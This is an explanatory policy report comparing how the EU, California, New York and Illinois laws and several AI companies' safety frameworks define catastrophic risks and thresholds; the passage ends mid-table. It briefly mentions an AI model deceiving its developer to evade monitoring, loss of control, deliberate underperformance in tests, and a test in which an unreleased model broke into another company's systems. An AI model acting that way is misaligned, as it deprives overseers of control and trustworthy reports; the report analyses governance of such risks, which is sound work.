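SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a loss of control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury. A model that enters a stranger's computer system during a test, without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, usually meets none of these criteria. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Two developers could therefore have very different numbers of intrusions and both correctly report none.

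SB 53 defines its key terms differently in two parts. The main part concerns harm from frontier models, while the part that protects whistleblowers covers harm from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. In the whistleblower part, unauthorised access to model weights can count as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage. Anyone mapping risk categories to SB 53 should state which part they are using.

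### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. The amending bill, introduced in January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the three exclusions and the rule on share values.

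California's law and the New York bill differ in what they require of developers. In California, a developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models. The New York bill requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. The change in wording is small, but it gives officials a better argument against a vague document. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial services department can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the state could later ask for information in a more comparable form without passing another law.

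Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The version that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028 and bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer. It also requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments.

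Only California's law is in force in December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duty to publish a framework begins a year later under the Senate's text.

### The laws side by side

The table describes the EU rules as they apply to companies that have signed the Code. The New York and Illinois columns follow the bill texts described above.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois act |
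|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Type of harm | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, always including the four specified risks | Death, serious injury or property damage from CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or evasion of control | Same as California | Same as California |
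| Size of harm | No figure; a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, unless they rebut the presumption | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same limits, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same limits as California |
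| What must be published | Summaries of the framework and model reports, in limited circumstances | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Time to report an incident | Depends on severity; 2 days for some harm to critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

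The differences in the row on who is covered can distort a comparison of developers, whatever risk categories the laws use. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is above the EU threshold but at half the threshold in the American state laws. Its developer might publish nothing under the state laws because they don't require it to, and a reader could mistake this for secrecy or a lack of risk.

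Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below California's threshold even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's original law covered distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones), but the amendment removed that provision. The threshold may also come to cover many models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above that level by 2030. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

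#### A manipulation campaign with no deaths

Suppose a political group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters and tell each one the lie most likely to keep them at home on election day. Nobody dies and no property is damaged.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks in the EU's Code, so a developer that has signed the Code should have assessed this danger before releasing the model. Meta, which has not signed, would still have to consider the danger if it amounts to a systemic risk under the Act, but would not have to give manipulation its own category.

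The three state laws don't cover the campaign, for two separate reasons. Manipulating voters isn't one of the events they list, and the campaign causes no death, injury or property damage. If a model acting alone tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, that could qualify as theft by false pretense.

#### A cyberattack that costs $600 million

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent locks a large shipping company's computers and causes $600 million in damage. In the EU, this falls under cyber offence and perhaps also loss of control. Neither category requires a minimum amount of damage, so the developer can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that the damage would be too small.

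The agent did one of the things listed in the state laws, but the damage was $400 million below their threshold. If criminals had been directing the agent, the attack would probably not qualify even with $2 billion in damage, because it would have had human oversight. The damage figure is also open to dispute, because estimates for cyberattacks often include lost sales and staff overtime, and neither is clearly "damage to, or loss of, property". An unsupervised attack on a hospital that seriously injured 51 patients would meet the size condition regardless of the financial damage.

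The developer might have no duty to report the $600 million attack as a critical safety incident, but it could hardly leave the danger of a larger attack out of its next published risk assessment. The definition concerns foreseeable risk, and a developer whose model has just caused damage on that scale would struggle to argue that a billion-dollar attack is unforeseeable.

These cases make premise 2 hard to defend in its general form. A company category for manipulation has a counterpart in the EU's Code but not in the state laws. A category for helping human hackers matches the EU's cyber offence category but falls mostly outside California's definition. A claim that a category matches the law therefore needs to specify which law. Some company categories, such as discrimination, fall mainly under other statutes. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Colorado and other states regulate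 discrimination through rules on how people use AI systems, separately from their rules for frontier developers.

### Legal duties and self-written frameworks

The laws also differ in what a developer must do once a risk falls within the definition. Article 55 gives every provider the same duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 also has some uniform duties, such as reporting incidents and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But for managing the risk itself, it mainly requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. A developer that violates its framework can be fined, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety that the framework must meet.

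Under SB 53, a company could well comply by publishing a thin framework with a very high threshold. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that a company could even comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. That is probably too strong, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" those risks, and a statement that the company does nothing arguably isn't one. The group also objects that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. This is right, although the company has to publish a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see the change.

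Suppose Company A promises that outside experts will test every model before release, and Company B promises only to "consider" outside testing. If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, only Company A has violated its framework, and it could be fined up to $1 million. Ranking the two by violations would put Company B first, even though it protected the public no better. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less.

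The Illinois audit doesn't remove this problem. The auditor reports whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The report is useful evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments, and auditors can see unredacted documents that the public can't. But a clean audit of B and a critical audit of A would not show that B's models are safer.

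New York's original RAISE Act took a different approach, and Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols. "Reasonable" is vague, but a court can apply it to every company, including one that promised very little. The amendment replaced that text with California's structure.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, makes a good case for California's approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A fixed list of tests from 2024 would already be badly out of date. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. If so, more countries and states may end up with rules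 that are easy to update but don't provide a good basis for ranking companies.

The contrast with the EU is also smaller than it appears from Article 55 alone. CSET points out that signatories to the Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must set measurable levels in advance, which makes the levels harder to relax just before a release, and the AI Office can question the result. Still, two signatories can assess the same cyber risk under the same duty and accept different amounts of it.

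The EU and California also differ in who can read the frameworks. The AI Office receives each signatory's full framework within five business days after it is completed. The public may get only a summary, and only when the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore compare signatories on the four specified risks, but customers and researchers mostly can't. In California, anyone can read the large developers' frameworks, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Because these frameworks must all address the same ten topics, readers can compare what each company promises on, for example, outside testing or internal use. However, compliance alone doesn't show that one company's promises are as strict as another's.

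## Categories in company frameworks, public commitments and internal targets

Whether company categories match legal ones (premise 2) also depends on which company document is compared with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary framework and a separate legal compliance document, and neither company lists the same categories in both.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at the time of an AI summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards,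 explain how the company chose them and give examples. If no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul commitments don't list risks. Each signatory decided for itself which risks were severe, and could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting. Two companies could both keep the commitments in full without sharing a category, so compliance doesn't show which risks a company covers. This flexibility was probably reasonable in 2024, when only a few companies had a framework and everyone expected the science to change.

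Companies chose fairly similar risk categories. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic and other developers founded, gives the industry's reasons for covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The Forum considers frameworks most valuable for a risk when a frontier model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instant or irreversible.

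OpenAI uses similar criteria, with one addition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurability criterion is likely to create gaps between company and legal categories. A danger can be serious even if nobody has a good test for it, and neither the EU's definition of systemic risk nor California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers that are hard to measure.

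### What the voluntary frameworks list

The table shows the categories in six voluntary frameworks. Companies revise these documents often and may have replaced some of the 2025 versions. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models. It wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing.

| Developer | Framework | Categories |
|---|---|---|
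| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (separate thresholds for known and novel ones); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |
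| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, July 2025 | Misuse; loss of control; accidents; systemic risks |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how companies identify risks and found no public framework for at least one of them. Such a company cannot be included in a table of frameworks, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has no risk categories or keeps them private.

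Chemical and biological weapons come closest to a common category, since xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory cover them under malicious use and misuse. In other cases, the names differ more than the content. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "automated R&D" covers energy, robotics, weapons and AI, which makes the written category broader than OpenAI's "AI self-improvement". But Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research under that heading, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

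Surprisingly, Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber offence. Anthropic says it assesses cybersecurity outside the policy, so comparing the policy with OpenAI's could wrongly suggest that Anthropic neglects cyberattacks. The company restricts hacking-related uses of its models, lets security professionals apply for exemptions, and gave vetted organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in their own software.

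Anthropic has asked governments to treat cyber as a catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four categories in Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Anthropic updated its own policy a month later but still did not include a cyber threshold, possibly because the policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or a breakdown of global systems. The two documents therefore differ on which risks count as catastrophic.

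#### How the lists change

Companies also move risks in and out of their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought those capabilities called for stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered. It added AI research as a category at the same time. Its 2025 versions had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but version 3.4 mentions only chemical and biological ones.

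OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, introduced "Research Categories" for risks that could be severe but don't yet meet the company's criteria. They include long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. A table that marks each risk only as covered or not covered would either overstate or understate what OpenAI does about nuclear threats, for example.

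OpenAI's list may soon change again. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite. The announcement followed a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. Two weeks after the announcement, it explained in *Path to Astra* that it had used the existing framework to rate its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating.

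The companies also differ in how they look for risks that aren't on their lists. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind promised to keep checking for other areas of severe risk. Anthropic's policy at the time had no specific step for finding new areas before a release, although the company's general testing might uncover some. Anthropic has since started publishing regular risk reports, which must explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. This requirement is still less demanding than the open search for new risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

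### Separate documents for the law

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. This document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code.

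The table compares each company's voluntary framework with its compliance document. The Anthropic compliance column follows the company's own July 2026 summary.

| Risk | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Research category | Yes, with threat models still in development |
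| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | In part, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Yes | In part, through research categories | Yes, though most risk tiers are exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes | Under loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes, but exploratory |

The compliance documents look far more alike than the voluntary ones because both companies took their headings largely from the same legal texts. Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as a statute defines it, and that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. It wants the voluntary policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important.

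Premise 2 comes closest to being true for compliance documents, where the categories match partly because of copying. It fails for the voluntary frameworks, which are usually a better guide to what a company would worry about without a legal duty. For example, in the compliance documents, Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to treat nuclear weapons as a main category, but OpenAI explains in its document that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

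Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework may give a company a legal advantage. Anthropic has designated its compliance framework as the one it publishes under SB 53, so breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy would probably not bring a fine, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply. A company in this position has some reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, and a reader who checks only the compliance framework would miss them.

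#### One document for two laws

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" in its compliance document to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. Its "loss of control" category, for example, covers the inability to direct, change or shut down a model, which is close to the EU concept, and adds California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. The category is therefore broader than either legal one. This is convenient for OpenAI, but an official reading the document can't assume that every risk under "loss of control" counts under both laws.

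OpenAI's combined definition includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, but it leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts towards the 50. OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", so the definition doesn't exclude a cyberattack that injures 60 patients and kills nobody. Still, anyone who relied on OpenAI's wording instead of the statute would get the law's threshold wrong.

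OpenAI's voluntary framework and its legal compliance document share some categories, such as cyber, but may apply them to a model at different times. Under the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The compliance document covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight. Astra needed stricter protection under the voluntary framework before its release, when much of the compliance document might not yet have applied.

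METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, has a clearer format. METR marked which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. If companies did the same, an outsider could separate the legal wording from the company's own choices without comparing three texts line by line. METR doesn't present the template as a good level of safety, and warns that its measures may not be enough for the risks they address.

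### Manipulation in one document after another

Companies have added harmful manipulation to these documents, or removed it, more often than any other category. It also shows that a heading can be a poor guide to what a company does.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

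The EU went in the opposite direction three months later, when the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. Google DeepMind added the category in September 2025 in version 3.0 of its framework, as the course notes *Frontier Safety Frameworks* also record. DeepMind said it was concerned about people misusing models to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and that the category built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. California's SB 53, enacted the same month, has no equivalent category.

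Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it didn't list manipulation among the risks covered. By July 2026, its summary of the same framework included harmful manipulation. Either Anthropic added the category in between or the first summary left it out. Anthropic hasn't given a specific reason for including it, but the framework covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the category probably came from the Code. Anthropic also studies election integrity separately.

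Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, as a category in its compliance framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has published no risk tiers for it, although it has three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three categories but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. Its reason is that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

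OpenAI has good reason to monitor for influence operations. They need fake accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, and a test of one model in one conversation can't measure any of those. The company can also see patterns across many users that no pre-release test would reveal. But monitoring only works once a campaign has begun, and it doesn't work on open-weight models that run on someone else's computers. OpenAI also rated its models for persuasion before 2025, so it evidently once thought some kind of test was worth running.

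The disagreement matters legally because the Code requires tests and preset limits for manipulation too. Judging by its public text, OpenAI appears to have adopted the Code's category but not yet the full procedure that goes with it. That text is only a summary, and the AI Office may have received something more detailed. Google DeepMind's addition is a stronger sign of adoption, since it defined a level of capability that would call for action.

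The lists are a poor guide to Meta's and xAI's legal duties. Neither company had a separate category for manipulation in the frameworks above. xAI still has to assess manipulation, perhaps as part of "malicious use", because it signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed and may not have to. Someone who compared only the two frameworks would miss this difference.

Even the definition of harmful manipulation varies. METR's covers attempts to influence large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so it would include a model that persuades one general to ignore a warning. OpenAI's starts with the "strategic distortion of human behavior", but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The case of the general might fit that broad opening, but it is very different from the examples. One company could test for election propaganda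 and another for the deception of officials, and both could report that they had covered harmful manipulation.

### Internal development targets

Most developers keep their internal development targets private, but Anthropic has published some of its targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap since 24 February 2026.

Anthropic sorts its roadmap goals by type of work (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), not by risk category. Its voluntary policy ties several of them to a risk category by listing them as its plan for automated research. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals if its models reach the threshold for automated research. Most of these goals would also help against other risks. Better protection of model weights, for example, makes it harder to steal a model and use it for biological weapons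 or cyberattacks.

These public goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will openly grade its own progress toward them. It can change them, though it says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't meet it.

#### The red-teaming target

The clearest example is a target for red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find such weaknesses through a "bug bounty". It aimed to build its own method, probably with a lot of automation, that would outperform the hundreds of bounty participants combined, and it set a deadline of 1 January 2027.

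Anthropic reported success on 19 October 2026, more than two months early. Between 20 April and 11 September, it had run bounties against the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then tested its automated system with the same eight questions against three generations of filters, making 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of these and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

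This meaningfully improves Anthropic's ability to find problems, but it doesn't measure how well the filters resist attacks. An automated attacker that wins 23 times out of 24 may be very good, or the filters may have many weaknesses left to find. Safety depends on whether Anthropic then fixes the weaknesses it finds, and on how long the next attack takes.

The 24 results also aren't 24 independent trials, because the same eight questions appear three times. All eight concern biological weapons, although Anthropic wrote the goal for its safeguards in general and placed it under automated research in its policy. Someone who looked up the goal under that heading would find a result about a different risk. The method would plausibly work on other filters, but this comparison doesn't test that.

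The reported numbers also differ slightly from the goal. They measure whether the system beat the best single submission on each question, while the goal was to beat everything that hundreds of participants found. Anthropic also judged that its system's findings were more substantial in aggregate, which is closer to the goal. The company made that judgment itself and plans to publish more detail.

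#### Delayed and retired goals

Anthropic's other updates are more mixed, which makes them more believable. In May it postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It later reported that it had broadly achieved the aims but had prioritized other work over matching physical security. It also finished a report on how long to keep user data, then decided not to set another public goal on the subject.

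In October Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which was about keeping its models in line with the constitution that describes their intended values. For that goal, it had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It also admitted testing its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned.

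A count of completed goals would not show any of this. It would also favour companies that choose easy goals, much as a law that enforces self-written frameworks can favour a company that promises little. Anthropic's security goal for July 2027 is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The public roadmap has redactions, so outsiders may have trouble judging how hard that is.

#### Targets at other companies

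In its August 2026 post, OpenAI described a more operational target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

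This target is fairly directly connected to a risk category. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools. But the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring detects something. A company with a poor detector could easily meet the same target, because the activity it missed wouldn't be counted. The post doesn't include figures for how often OpenAI meets the target or how much activity goes undetected.

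xAI's August 2025 framework has numerical goals that work more like conditions for release. One is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and another is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. A rival could run MASK on its own model, so the second goal is easier to compare across companies than Anthropic's bounty result. It is also a rather undemanding goal, since a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still meet it.

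#### Progress against a company's own past

Suppose two companies each aim to halve the share of attacks that get past their biological-weapons filters. The first reduces it from 40% to 20% and meets its target, while the second reduces it from 4% to 3% and misses. If their tests were identical, the second company's filters would still be far better. The target doesn't show this because it measures change from each company's own starting point.

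Anthropic's red-teaming result has the same limitation because it is measured against human participants. If another developer's automated system beat that developer's own bounty participants in only 12 of 24 cases, the system might be worse, but the developer might also have attracted better attackers by paying higher rewards, or its filters might have left little for anyone to find. Anthropic's managers can still use the result to judge whether the new method finds more than the old one did. To compare the two companies' filters, someone would have to run the same attacks against both.

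## One category, different thresholds

Two developers can list the same risk and still act at very different levels of danger. Premise 3, however, holds that thresholds within a category are set at the same level, or that a reader can convert one into another. Conversion needs a common scale, which is a separate problem. Whether the levels are the same is easier to check, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI also each announced in 2026 that they had reached one of their own thresholds.

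### Cyber offence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. As quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model would qualify by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can write working attacks on previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected critical systems, with no human involved. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against such targets when given only a general goal.

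Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyberattack threshold. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described a worrying ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said the exact threshold wasn't clear yet. Version 3.0 dropped the passage in February 2026 without setting a threshold.

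OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while DeepMind's depend on how much harm to expect. Suppose a model can break into ordinary company networks unaided, and its developer gives it only to 50 security firms. The model reaches OpenAI's High level regardless of who has access to it. To apply DeepMind's threshold, someone has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. That estimate could be very low if the 50 firms are careful, or very high if it assumes a public release, and the threshold's wording doesn't specify which to assume.

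Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High threshold and DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but note that a model could reach OpenAI's without reaching DeepMind's. Both points seem right, because the two companies worry about similar attacks but would accept different evidence that a model makes them likely. OpenAI's approach is easier to test before a release because it doesn't require a forecast of what criminals will do. DeepMind's is closer to what the public cares about, but much harder for an outsider to check.

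Companies also assume different attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds of several more developers. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's High level covers low- to medium-skilled attackers, and its Critical level adds well-funded experts. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

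These assumptions make it hard even to rank the thresholds from strict to lax. A model that lets an expert work ten times faster could cross a threshold written for experts but stay below one written for beginners, because it may be useless to a beginner who can't set up the tools. A model that walks a beginner through a well-known attack could do the reverse, because it may teach an expert nothing.

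The names of the levels also don't show how the thresholds compare. Amazon's "Critical" threshold covers models that can help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable flaws, which is arguably closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical".

### Biological weapons

The thresholds for biological weapons are more alike. Anthropic has one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold similarly concerns people with basic relevant training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. DeepMind's threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources and, like its cyber threshold, depends on whether the model's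 help would add severe expected harm.

A model that gave a biology graduate real help with a known pathogen would probably concern all three companies, but they might disagree about how much help is enough to cross their thresholds. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, while Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline for its threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the attacker in unusual detail, as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do what would require one of the world's few hundred top specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The weapon must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new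 threat, or that can complete the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human help. A model could therefore be Critical at OpenAI because it can run that equipment to produce a known pathogen, even if it can't provide the specialist expertise that Anthropic's threshold requires.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

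Anthropic says it changed the wording to better match the threat it is concerned about. This may well be true, because a model that summarises papers quickly helps almost any research team but is far from replacing a world-class weapons designer. But the models Anthropic described in August might well have met the old wording. Someone who reads only that a model is below the threshold can't tell whether the model is weak or the threshold has changed.

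### Automated AI research

AI research can speed up without anyone misusing a model, so these thresholds don't involve an attacker. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

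Progress has doubled when a single year brings as much as two normal years would. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a single year would have to bring about 81-fold to count as doubled progress. The policy warns that this isn't the same as making researchers twice as productive, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

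A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. DeepMind sets one threshold at AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another at a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost as people.

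All three companies therefore use the speed of progress as a sign of danger, and Anterola and colleagues argue that one minimum threshold could cover all their wording, but the companies' numbers differ. A sustained doubling in the speed of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but would be far below the speed OpenAI treats as a sign of Critical. A model that did the research at four times the cost of human staff would be cheap enough to meet Anthropic's first condition but probably not DeepMind's.

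Anthropic has also struggled to define its own threshold, which it admits in its policy "has proven difficult to operationalize". It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025. In the February 2026 version, it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and in April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In July it changed the threshold again so that only the overall pace of progress counts. If a chip shortage halves that pace and AI tools double it, the threshold isn't met, even though AI is making an enormous difference. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady pace doesn't qualify.

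### Baselines, and how accepted risk can drift

The table sorts the thresholds by type, assumed actor and baseline, meaning what each company compares its model with.

| Threshold | Type | Assumed actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: OpenAI, High and Critical | Capability | None named | None stated |
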